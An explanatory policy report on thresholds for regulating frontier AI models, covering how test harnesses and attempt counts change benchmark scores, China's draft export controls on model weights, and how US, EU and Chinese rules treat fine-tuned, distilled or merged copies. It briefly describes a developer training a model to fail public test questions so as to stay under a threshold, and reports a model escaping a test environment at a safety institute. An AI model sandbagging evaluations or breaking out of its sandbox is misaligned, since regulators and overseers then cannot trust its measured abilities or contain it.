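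The order's disclaimer about mandatory licences did not prevent any of this, because the disclaimer limits only the order's own section on frontier models, and the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Critics concluded that the scheme was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it de facto involuntary licensing and points to OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of companies on 26 June at the government's request.

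Naming a model is fast and avoids arguments about scores, but a developer can't tell in advance which ability will prompt a letter or what change would avoid one. The method also suits closed models much better than open ones. Anthropic could switch its models off and bring one back with stronger safeguards, but a developer can't do that once other people have downloaded the weights. Those people could also rename a copy, and the January 2025 export rule exempted open weights anyway.

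### Why one model has many scores

A regulator who prefers a published threshold has to account for how testers run the model, because its score depends on that as well as on its weights. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

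The difference came from the harness, the software that presents the puzzles to the model and passes its moves back. The foundation got the lower score with its standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. It got the higher score with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. An 80% threshold would have covered Astra if it was tested with the second harness, but not with the standard one.

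The standard harness is fairer for ranking companies, but the higher score seems more relevant to a safety threshold because a capable attacker will use the best software available. This applies especially to open-weight models, which anyone can connect to any harness.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* tries is:

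1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds one time in ten will solve a task within ten tries about 65% of the time. Some testers instead score the most common answer from many tries, which helps less when successes are rare. METR's comparison scores for a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols use the most common of 32 answers, while its BioLP-Bench scores for o1 and GPT-4o come from a single try. METR also notes that some of the scores come from models tested after safety training, which can lower a score by making a model refuse questions it could have answered.

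A flawed test can understate what a model can do. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real software bugs, and a program checks whether each fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had checks that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that fixed every bug correctly could therefore score only about 84%, or less if the remaining problems had similar flaws.

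The same audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise a score because a model may reproduce a memorized fix it could not have worked out. The two faults affect the score in opposite directions, and the final score doesn't show how large each effect is.

### Secret and public tests

Tests are usually kept secret to guard against models that have already seen the questions. Under a legal threshold, however, a developer may want a low score. If the questions are public, the developer can train a model to fail only those questions while leaving the underlying skill almost untouched. Secret questions would force it to suppress the whole skill, making the model worse for paying customers who want, for example, help finding flaws in their own code. Secrecy therefore discourages this kind of evasion but cannot prevent it.

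Secret test questions are also easier to protect when a model's weights are open, because a tester can download them and run the model on a machine with no internet connection. Testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers.

The main problem with secrecy is that outsiders cannot check the test. OpenAI's auditors could find the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them. If the NSA's benchmark has similar faults, a developer whose model is wrongly designated will struggle to prove the error. Under the executive order, agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which gives developers no right to see them. The newsletter writer hightechir points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a company can learn whether its model is covered only by taking part in the supposedly voluntary scheme. A university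 group or a small foreign laboratory may have no practical way to take part.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified and adding a public screen, based on compute or capability, that tells developers whether to expect a review. This seems the best arrangement for a binding law too. School exams work in a similar way, with a public syllabus and pass mark but secret questions. A regulator could also publish test questions after replacing them, and let independent reviewers with security clearance examine the current ones. Developers could then challenge the method without seeing the current questions.

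### What the rule has to specify

Even with a secret test, a regulator can publish the conditions under which it will run the model. At a minimum, the written rule should fix five things:

- The version of the test. When Epoch AI corrected its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark in June 2026, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, as its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains. A threshold of 50% on the old version would not mean the same thing on the new one.
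- The tools, including the harness, and whether the model can run programs or search the internet.
- The number of attempts at each task, and whether one success is enough or the most common answer counts.
- The budget for computation on each task and for the testers' own work, including any further training they do before the test.
- The margin of error, and who gets the benefit of the doubt.

A test's margin of error can easily decide whether a model crosses a threshold. If a test's *n* tasks are a random sample of the tasks the regulator cares about, and a model solves a share *p* of them, the standard error is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). On a test with 70 tasks, the size of the British institute's set of short cyber exercises, a model that scores 45% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way, so its true ability could be anywhere from 33% to 57%.

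Suppose the threshold is 50%. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that its model is below the line, the model may solve at most 28 of the 70 tasks. If the regulator has to show that the model is above it, the model must solve at least 42. A model that solves between 29 and 41 is covered under the first rule and exempt under the second. When the weights will be open, wrongly exempting a model is worse than wrongly covering one, so it makes sense to put the burden on the developer. A longer test narrows this range, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks.

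Comparing a model with a reference model avoids some of this work, because testers can run both with the same tools, number of attempts and budget. The reference model must stay available and unchanged for several years. An open-weight model suits this well because the regulator can keep its own copy of the files, whereas the developer of a closed model may update or retire it.

Test conditions also go out of date as tools improve. Under METR's template, companies that have reached its stricter stage repeat their evaluations at least every six months, partly for this reason. With open weights, a test after release comes too late, so the test before release has to allow for better tools and larger budgets than most users have at the time.

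## China's draft export controls on model weights

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft rule that would require a licence to send the weights of some large AI models abroad. The draft combines thresholds for compute, size and ranking. It matters outside China because many foreign developers build on Chinese open-weight models.

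### What the announcement proposes

Since 2001 the Commerce Ministry has regularly updated a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials. The government had already added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American assets (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

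Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) counts 14 proposed bans and 26 proposed licence requirements. Six of the bans and 17 of the licence requirements concern AI, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis of the catalogue by a Beijing law firm. The table lists the entries most relevant to models. An agent here is an AI system that plans a task and carries it out with software tools.

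| Technology | Proposed control |
|---|---|
| Core technology of a large model that meets a compute, size or ranking test | Licence |
| Large models trained on China's "important data" and provided as a service | Licence |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and provided as a service | Ban |
| AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks | Licence |
| Agents above set performance levels | Licence |
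| Such agents, if meant mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban |
| AI that writes and mutates malicious code, above set levels and able to attack those systems | Ban |

Besides finished weights, the first entry covers key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, the model's design, and methods for training it or running it faster. A company therefore could not avoid the licence by handing over a late checkpoint instead of the final model.

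The ministry explained what counts as an export in a set of questions and answers, which the Chinese technology news site IT之家 published in full in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Restricted technology counts as exported when it moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. A company needs no licence to let a customer in Brazil send questions to a restricted model through a website or an app, because the customer receives only answers. It does need a licence to give that customer the weights or to run the model on foreign servers, even its own. The ministry proposes automatic licences for open-source releases and an exemption for technology that is already public, so the controls would be lighter for open weights than the table suggests.

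### What already applies

The comment period closed on 15 November, and the proposed bans and licences will have no legal force until the ministries adopt a revised catalogue. Akin's analysis, posted on 20 November but apparently written before the deadline, describes the range of controlled technologies as unsettled.

One requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses someone abroad to use it, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other situations. Companies must also register exports they had begun but not completed by 16 October.

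The provision on foreign control seems to respond to Meta's deal to buy Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to the deal in December 2025, and the Chinese authorities had it reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk argues that a similar sale would in future need an export licence, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

None of these situations explicitly includes uploading weights for anyone to download. Uploading probably counts as licensing, though, because an open-weight licence permits people abroad to use the model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example, and ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. Early practice also supports this reading. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* says that on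 22 October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing.

Registration evidently did not delay the two companies for long. It is a filing, not a request for approval (National Law Review, 2026), and exporters judge for themselves whether the draft covers their technology. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim registration scheme, and thinks the government is gathering data before deciding what to license.

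### Any one test is enough

A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of these tests:

- training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten at the time of export.

Early press reports differed in how they described the entry. An Associated Press report, published by Boston 25 News as *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, mentioned size and world-leading ability but not compute. The Straits Times wrote that the restrictions would apply to models trained on "important data" that also had two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) listed all three tests and treated important data separately.

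The draft's wording supports Shivam. ChinaTalk, which quotes the Chinese text, reports that exceeding any of the three thresholds is enough, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal call them alternative conditions. The law firm also shows that important data must be a separate entry, because it has its own exemptions. A model is exempt from that entry if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing the data. It is also exempt if the public can lawfully obtain the important data. Neither exemption applies to the entry with the three thresholds.

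Under The Straits Times' reading, Moonshot could send the weights of a three-trillion-parameter model abroad without a licence as long as it had trained the model on ordinary web pages and books. Under the correct reading, Moonshot would need a licence because of the model's size alone.

### Compute and size

According to Epoch AI estimates reported by ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released as of 20 October had exceeded the draft's compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that. The ministry said it had consulted international practice, and California's law and President Biden's 2023 order use the same threshold, but they were written for companies with far more chips.

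Chinese developers have made up for the shortage partly with sparse models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion of them for each token, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba unveils largest AI model Qwen3.8-Max as competition intensifies*. At six operations per active parameter per token, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A model of the same size that used every parameter would reach it after about 7 trillion tokens.

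The size test avoids this problem by counting stored parameters. Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models since mid-2024 that exceed two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Business Standard puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. The draft exempts weights that are already public, so the test matters mostly for models that companies have not yet released.

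Many more models will probably pass two trillion parameters. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above one trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next ones to pass two trillion. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models of five to ten trillion. If other developers follow, two trillion will soon be an ordinary size for a large model, and the test will no longer single out the most advanced ones.

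Size is also a poor measure of the abilities that worry governments. Z.ai had no model above two trillion parameters in October, so its GLM-5.3, the model used in the Firefox attacks, is below the size threshold. A much larger model trained on little code could be above the threshold and useless for such attacks.

ChinaTalk points out that developers can also design models to stay under the parameter threshold. A company planning a model with 2.1 trillion parameters could build one with 1.9 trillion and probably lose very little performance. Shrinking a finished model is harder, because someone would have to cut just over a sixth of the parameters from Qwen3.8-Max, or about 29% from Kimi K3, and then test how much ability the model had lost.

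The size test has one advantage for open-weight models, because ordinary fine-tuning does not change a model's parameter count. A version of Kimi K3 fine-tuned for customer support would still have 2.8 trillion parameters. Under the compute test, a fine-tuned model could fall below the threshold if regulators count only the compute used for fine-tuning.

### How a top-ten test misfires

The draft's third test applies to models with "global leading capability". An explanatory note defines this as ranking in the world's top ten in public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations, Chinese or foreign, or by large industry platforms. The evaluations can measure overall performance, specialised abilities, how often people use the model, safety, training efficiency "or others". ChinaTalk observes that the note doesn't name a ranking body and that a top-ten place on any one of these measures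 could be enough to meet the test.

On some lists, the ranking test would cover models that reach neither the compute threshold nor the size threshold. SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation, placed DeepSeek-V4-Pro around fifth in the world, close to Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, according to HK01's *最新AI評測出爐*. No DeepSeek model had reached either threshold by October. This seems to favour the ranking test, since it can identify a capable model that is small or was trained with little compute. But SuperCLUE compared only 21 models, so almost half of them were in its top ten.

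The result also depends on how a list counts versions of the same model. Business Standard reports that when Qwen3.8-Max appeared on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' comparisons, it trailed Claude Fable 5 and three versions of Claude Opus for text, and only a version of Fable 5 for images. All of these models are from Anthropic. If a list ranks each version separately, a single American company could push a Chinese model from fifth to eleventh by releasing six new versions, and the Chinese developer might then no longer need a licence.

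A bigger problem is that the ranking is determined at the moment of export, as the National Law Review notes. Suppose a company finishes a model in March that ranks eighth in the world but is below the compute and size thresholds. It sells access through its own servers, which is not an export, and waits. By July, rivals have released three stronger models, and the company's model ranks eleventh. The company can now publish the weights without a licence, although the model is as capable as it was in March.

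A model has no ranking until someone outside the company tests it. A developer that releases its weights on launch day could therefore avoid the ranking test at the only point when a licence could still stop the weights from spreading. Moonshot gave testers up to 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and releasing its weights, but the draft would not require other developers to allow any time for testing.

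The controls can also cover weak models. A small, cheap model might be among the ten most used in the world because companies run it millions of times a day to sort emails. Another might rank high for safety because it refuses almost every risky request, which seems a strange reason to restrict its export. ChinaTalk warns that the usage measure in particular could cover weaker models.

Much of this makes more sense if the purpose is to protect a commercial lead. ChinaTalk lists the controls on frontier models among those that seem aimed mainly at protecting intellectual property, and the ministry promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced (IT之家 has the full statement). A country that wants to keep its best technology at home has little reason to guard a model that ten others have overtaken. But the ministry also said it wants to stop AI from getting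 out of control or spreading improperly, and a model's rank is the wrong measure for that purpose.

### Attack-capable systems and modified copies

The proposed bans deal with misuse more directly. One covers AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts it to evade defences or alters it to escape detection. According to Akin, the ban applies only if the technology reaches specified performance levels and can attack critical information infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems. The ministry said one reason for the ban was the danger that criminals or other hostile groups might obtain such tools.

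AI tools that find vulnerabilities would need only a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal attribute the lighter treatment to their use in defence as well as attack. The distinction makes sense for separate products, such as a scanner that a bank runs on its own software and a program that rewrites viruses until antivirus software misses them. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that can do both. The ban could cover such a model if it depends on what a technology can do, but probably would not if it depends on what the technology is mainly for, which is how the draft defines the banned agents. Developers would have good reason to want this settled, since the ministry proposes no automatic licences for banned technology.

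The ministry's questions and answers do not mention fine-tuned, pruned or merged copies. The closest provision exempts "lightweight" local deployment on users' own devices, such as a small model built into a phone. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that putting a compressed or distilled model on a foreign device may raise different issues from delivering the full weights, but they warn companies not to assume that the label "on-device" is enough. The ministry has not defined "lightweight", as the National Law Review points out.

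That leaves much room for argument. Suppose a company shrinks a restricted model to run on a powerful desktop computer, and the small version keeps most of the original's hacking ability. The company could call this lightweight deployment and say it needs no licence. An official could reply that the company is exporting restricted technology in a smaller file. The size test would support the company, because the small model would have far fewer than two trillion parameters. The ranking test might too, since a renamed copy appears on no leaderboard until someone submits it.

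### What developers had done by November

Several Chinese companies changed how they release models soon after the announcement. In a November article carried by Business Standard, Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month. Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, so users could not download the full model or modify it.

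Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the proposed ban on attack tools. The companies may well have had the ban in mind, but the article quotes none of them saying so. The only developer it quotes is Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who said at an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a threshold where they could do harm. That risk is a reason to weaken a model whether or not the government plans to restrict it.

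The companies had other reasons for caution. In October the security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing the weights in August, two months before the ministries announced their draft.

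The timing of Hy4 is hard to interpret. Pre-training a large model takes months, so if Tencent left hacking material out of the training data, it almost certainly decided to do so before 16 October. If it fine-tuned the finished model to be worse at hacking, it could have acted after the announcement. The draft could have been a motive even for an early decision, because the ministry says it consulted major companies before publication.

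Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights fits the draft well, because selling access to Qwen from servers in China would not count as an export, however large or highly ranked the model was. But Alibaba could also have decided to stop giving away its best model for commercial reasons. Its cloud business earns money from such access, and American companies keep the weights of their best models private for commercial reasons.

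Weakening a model's cyber abilities would do less to free it from the proposed controls, because it would not change the model's parameter count or training compute and might barely affect its overall ranking. It would help mainly with the ban on attack tools and the licence requirement for vulnerability finders. This makes it somewhat more plausible that Tencent and Moonshot had the ban in mind, if they were thinking about the draft at all.

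Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material from training is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no method eliminates the risk. Ding and Anderson do not report whether Tencent and Moonshot removed such material or fine-tuned their finished models instead. The choice could determine how easily someone who downloads the weights can restore the missing skills.

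## Whether a modified copy counts as a new model

Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people will modify them, and a law with a threshold needs a rule for the copies. Lawmakers have three options:

- A copy can inherit its parent's status. Every version of a covered model is then covered too, including one that a hospital fine-tunes on its discharge letters.
- A copy can start from zero, so that only the modifier's own training counts. Almost every copy then falls below the threshold, whatever it can do.
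- A copy can remain the same model in law until someone has trained it further by a stated amount. It then becomes a new model, and whoever trained it takes on the duties.

Setting a fixed amount of training as the threshold seems a sensible compromise, although several modifications can each stay below it and still add up to a great deal of training. The law also has to settle who owes the duties, because a copy may count as a covered model even though nobody who worked on it is responsible for it.

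### An example with three firms

Suppose a developer publishes Osprey, a model with 500 billion active parameters that it trained on 30 trillion tokens using 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A firm called Alder fine-tunes Osprey with another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the result. A second firm, Birch, does the same with Alder's version, and a third, Cedar, does the same with Birch's. Total training compute rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then 1.3 × 10²⁶, and then 1.5 × 10²⁶.

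Each firm adds 22% of Osprey's original compute, so no single step reaches a third, but together the firms add two thirds. Each step is very large for fine-tuning, using about four times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for the whole training of gpt-oss-120b. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training with 10²⁶ FLOP costs around $100 million, so each firm would spend about $20 million.

### A fixed amount in SB 1047

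Pistillo and Villalobos describe how the final version of California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have treated copies of covered models. A fine-tuned copy would have become a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned with less compute would have been a "covered model derivative", as would an unmodified copy, a copy modified in some other way, or a copy combined with other software.

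If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10²⁵ would cost about $30 million, so the $10 million condition would have exempted nobody until the price of compute fell by about two-thirds.

Osprey would have been exempt, since its 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is below the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning apparently counted only if the parent was already covered. On that reading, all three copies would also have been exempt, although each exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP in total. A court might have disagreed and treated Alder's copy as a covered model. Even then, Birch and Cedar would each have used too little compute to create another covered model.

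### Private copies under the export rule

The US export rule of January 2025, which the government does not enforce, counts later training toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that the count includes fine-tuning but not collecting or curating data. The rule exempts published weights, so Alder, Birch and Cedar could publish their copies without a licence.

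Whether a copy that a firm keeps private counts as a new model depends on how much training the firm added, and law-firm summaries differ on how much the rule allows. According to Mondaq, a closed model built on published weights stays exempt if the additional training is no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever is higher. Perkins Coie gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25%. Both pairs are plausible, since 10²⁵ is 10% of 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ is 25% of it. Another provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) does use 25%, letting approved foreign data centres fine-tune a controlled model without further permission if they use no more than that share of its original training operations.

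The discrepancy changes the result for Cedar if it keeps its copy private and wants to send the weights to a customer abroad. The copy is a controlled item by Mondaq's figures, because its 2 × 10²⁵ operations exceed an allowance of roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵. By Perkins Coie's figures, the copy is exempt. The same goes for Alder and Birch if they keep theirs private. This assumes that nobody has published a model trained with more compute, because the rule also exempts closed models that used less than the largest published one.

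Publishing a modified copy also resets the count of operations. Perkins Coie describes the allowance as a comparison between the closed model and the open-weight model it came from. Because Alder and Birch published their copies, Cedar has to count only its own 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If they had passed their copies along privately, Cedar's copy would have had 6 × 10²⁵ more operations than Osprey, the last published version, and would have exceeded both allowances.

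### One third of the original in Europe

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, a model that its original developer fine-tunes, distils or merges after the large pre-training run is still the same model, and the same duties continue. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes its "provider", the person legally responsible for it, only if the modification significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is additional training compute of more than one third of the original model's.

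The Commission chose a relative figure because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than training a small one on it. The formula *C* ≈ 6*ND* shows the effect. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of active parameters, *N*, unchanged, so it cancels out:

6*ND*(added) / 6*ND*(original) = *D*(added) / *D*(original)

In effect, a modifier becomes responsible when it trains the model on more than a third as much text as the original developer did, which for Osprey is more than 10 trillion tokens. An earlier draft set a much stricter, fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Alder, Birch and Cedar would each have exceeded that threshold by a factor of more than six thousand.

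Under the final guidelines, Osprey's developer owes the full systemic-risk duties because the model is well above the European threshold of 10²⁵. Alder, Birch and Cedar each use less than 3 × 10²⁵, one third of Osprey's compute, so none of them becomes a provider. The Commission's section on modifiers has no rule for adding up successive changes by different firms. If each firm may compare its training with the copy it started from, the amount a firm may add grows at every step. In that case, four firms that each added just under a third could more than triple a model's training compute without any of them becoming responsible for it.

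The result reverses if the three firms don't know how much compute went into Osprey. When a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for models with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each firm used about six times that much, so all three would become providers of a model with systemic risk and owe the full duties for the same work. The fallback prevents firms from escaping the rule by claiming ignorance, but it also makes their duties depend on what Osprey's developer chose to disclose.

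The duties also depend on the parent model. Someone who becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only the modification and the new training data. If the parent model has systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full evaluation, risk and security requirements. The Commission argues that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This seems to imply that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

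The guidelines are not binding law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The one-third threshold is also only an indicator, so the Commission could in principle hold a modifier responsible for a smaller change that made a model much more dangerous. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach that threshold.

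### Covered models without a covered developer

California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and has no separate allowance for modified copies. So on the most natural reading, Alder's copy is a frontier model at 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and so are the copies that Birch and Cedar make from it.

But the law puts its duties on a "frontier developer", which appears to mean someone who has personally used enough compute to pass the threshold. Osprey's developer used nine-tenths of that amount, and each of the other firms used a fifth. None of them would then be a frontier developer, even though three models would count as frontier models under California's law. The result is probably the same under New York's similar RAISE Act.

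The table shows who owes duties for Osprey and its copies under each rule.

| Rule | Osprey's developer | Alder, Birch and Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No duties | Probably none |
| Export class 4E091 (not enforced) | No licence needed | No licence needed for published copies; for private ones, law-firm summaries conflict |
| EU guidelines | Full systemic-risk duties | None if they know or can estimate Osprey's compute; full duties if not |
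| SB 53 and RAISE | No duties | Probably none, although their copies exceed 10²⁶ |

California could close this gap by making anyone who takes a model past 10²⁶ operations responsible for it, but then a firm that added a trivial amount of training to a model just below the threshold would have the same duties as a major laboratory. Requiring a minimum amount of added training would avoid that, but would again raise the question of how much is enough.

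### How much training makes a new model

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning toward a compute threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one step or several. They proposed this for President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Their rule would count Alder's 22% and put its copy of Osprey above 10²⁶ at the first step.

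They derive the figure from a scaling law in a 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model, in which a model's error falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.15). Errors in that data vary by about 1% by chance, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a fall of 2%, which they can attribute to the extra training with 95% confidence. If *x* is the added compute as a share of the original, then:

(1 + *x*)^(−0.15) = 0.98, which gives *x* ≈ 0.144

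The 15% figure is 14.4% rounded up. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure is less exact than it looks. The exponent seems to apply only to the part of the error that more training can remove. If so, a 2% fall in total error would take considerably more than 14.4%. The scaling law also describes training on general text, whereas people usually fine-tune on material chosen for a particular skill.

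Pistillo and Villalobos give evidence that much smaller amounts of compute can matter. In the three families of fine-tuned models they plot, including Minerva, which Google trained further on mathematics, fine-tuning always used less than 10% of the original compute. Yet it could improve test scores substantially, particularly on narrow tasks. They also cite a training method that greatly improved performance with only 0.1 to 1% of the original compute. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill can't rely on a 15% threshold, though 15% may be a fair estimate of when fine-tuning starts to improve a model generally.

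A clause about modified copies does not cover distillation, because the new "student" model has none of its teacher's weights. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a large model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a smaller student that falls below it. The European guidelines seem to cover this case if the same company trains both models, because they treat a provider's own later development, including distillation, as part of the same model. They do not cover cases where a company distils a rival's model.

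Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods can reduce the compute needed for a given ability by up to about ten times. This is a round figure drawn from very different results:

- Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but that is a saving in size, not a direct measurement of compute.
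- In a comparison of language models trained with and without distillation, the best students matched the others with 60% less compute, a saving of only 2.5 times.
- The developers of MiniMA distilled it from a version of Llama 2 using 50 times less compute.

The savings also depend on what counts as equal ability. A student may match its teacher on the tests its developers chose and do much worse on others. The figure of "up to ten times" suggests that the savings can be large, but it is too imprecise for calculating a legal threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos nevertheless suggest using it that way, which would lower the American threshold to 10²⁵ for distilled models and the European one to 10²⁴. They also suggest covering a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold. That avoids estimating the savings, but regulators would have to know which model was the teacher, and a company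 that distils a rival's model without permission is unlikely to tell them.

The estimate for model expansion, a saving of 20 to 76%, has a similar weakness. The 76% comes from DeiT-B, an image model. The same method saved 60% on a small GPT model and 39% on BERT-Base, an early language model. Another method saved 45% on BERT-Base but only 22.5% on GPT2-Medium. Osprey has more than a thousand times as many active parameters as any of these models, so its savings could be quite different.

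Pistillo and Villalobos think that when a small model is expanded into a larger one, the European threshold probably includes the compute used for both the original training and the expansion, since the Act refers to "cumulative" compute. But if one firm publishes the small model and another expands it, the second firm becomes responsible only if it uses more than a third of the original compute or otherwise changes the model significantly.

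### Pruning, compression and merging

Some changes to a model take almost no training. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little, sometimes whole layers at a time. Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. Merging combines the weights of several models, most simply by averaging them.

Pruning, quantisation and merging have different effects on a size count. Pruning lowers the number of parameters. Quantisation from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size but leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a size threshold should count parameters, not gigabytes. Averaging two models of equal size also leaves the number unchanged. However, someone could combine two models of 1.2 trillion parameters side by side in one sparse model of nearly 2.4 trillion, with little or no new training. That would put it above the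 two-trillion line in China's draft.

A compute count can go wrong in other ways. Suppose someone prunes Osprey from 500 billion active parameters to 300 billion. An inspector who applies the usual formula to the smaller model gets:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The true figure is still 9 × 10²⁵, because Osprey's developer did all that training before anyone deleted the weights.

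Merging models makes it unclear how much training compute to count. Suppose Alder and Birch each fine-tune Osprey separately with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Cedar averages their two copies. Adding the copies' totals gives 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but that counts Osprey's training twice. Counting each piece of training once gives 1.3 × 10²⁶, and counting only Cedar's own work gives almost nothing. The middle figure is the sensible one, but a regulator needs a record of which models Cedar used and where they came from to calculate it.

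Existing rules treat these changes differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security rule includes quantised or fine-tuned versions among the foreign-made weights it controls. SB 1047 would have treated a pruned or quantised copy of a covered model as a derivative. None of these changes reaches the European threshold of one third of the original model's compute, so the Commission would have to show that the change was significant in some other way.

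### Whether small modifiers should have duties

Most modified models come from people who could not afford a safety evaluation. Pistillo and Villalobos report that Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, by the end of 2024. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Testing each of those Llama versions for a week would take one person more than 1,500 years. Nearly all of that time would go to checking customer-service bots, translation tools and similar products, and the testing would often cost far more than any harm they could do.

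Small developers that modify a model may also be unable to test it well. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that such developers may lack the access to the underlying model, or the information about it, that they need to find and reduce new risks. The original developer knows the model better but cannot predict every change that others will make. Williams and colleagues also warn that regulation tends to burden small organisations most. The European Commission gives a similar reason for its high threshold, which it expects to exempt the vast majority of developers.

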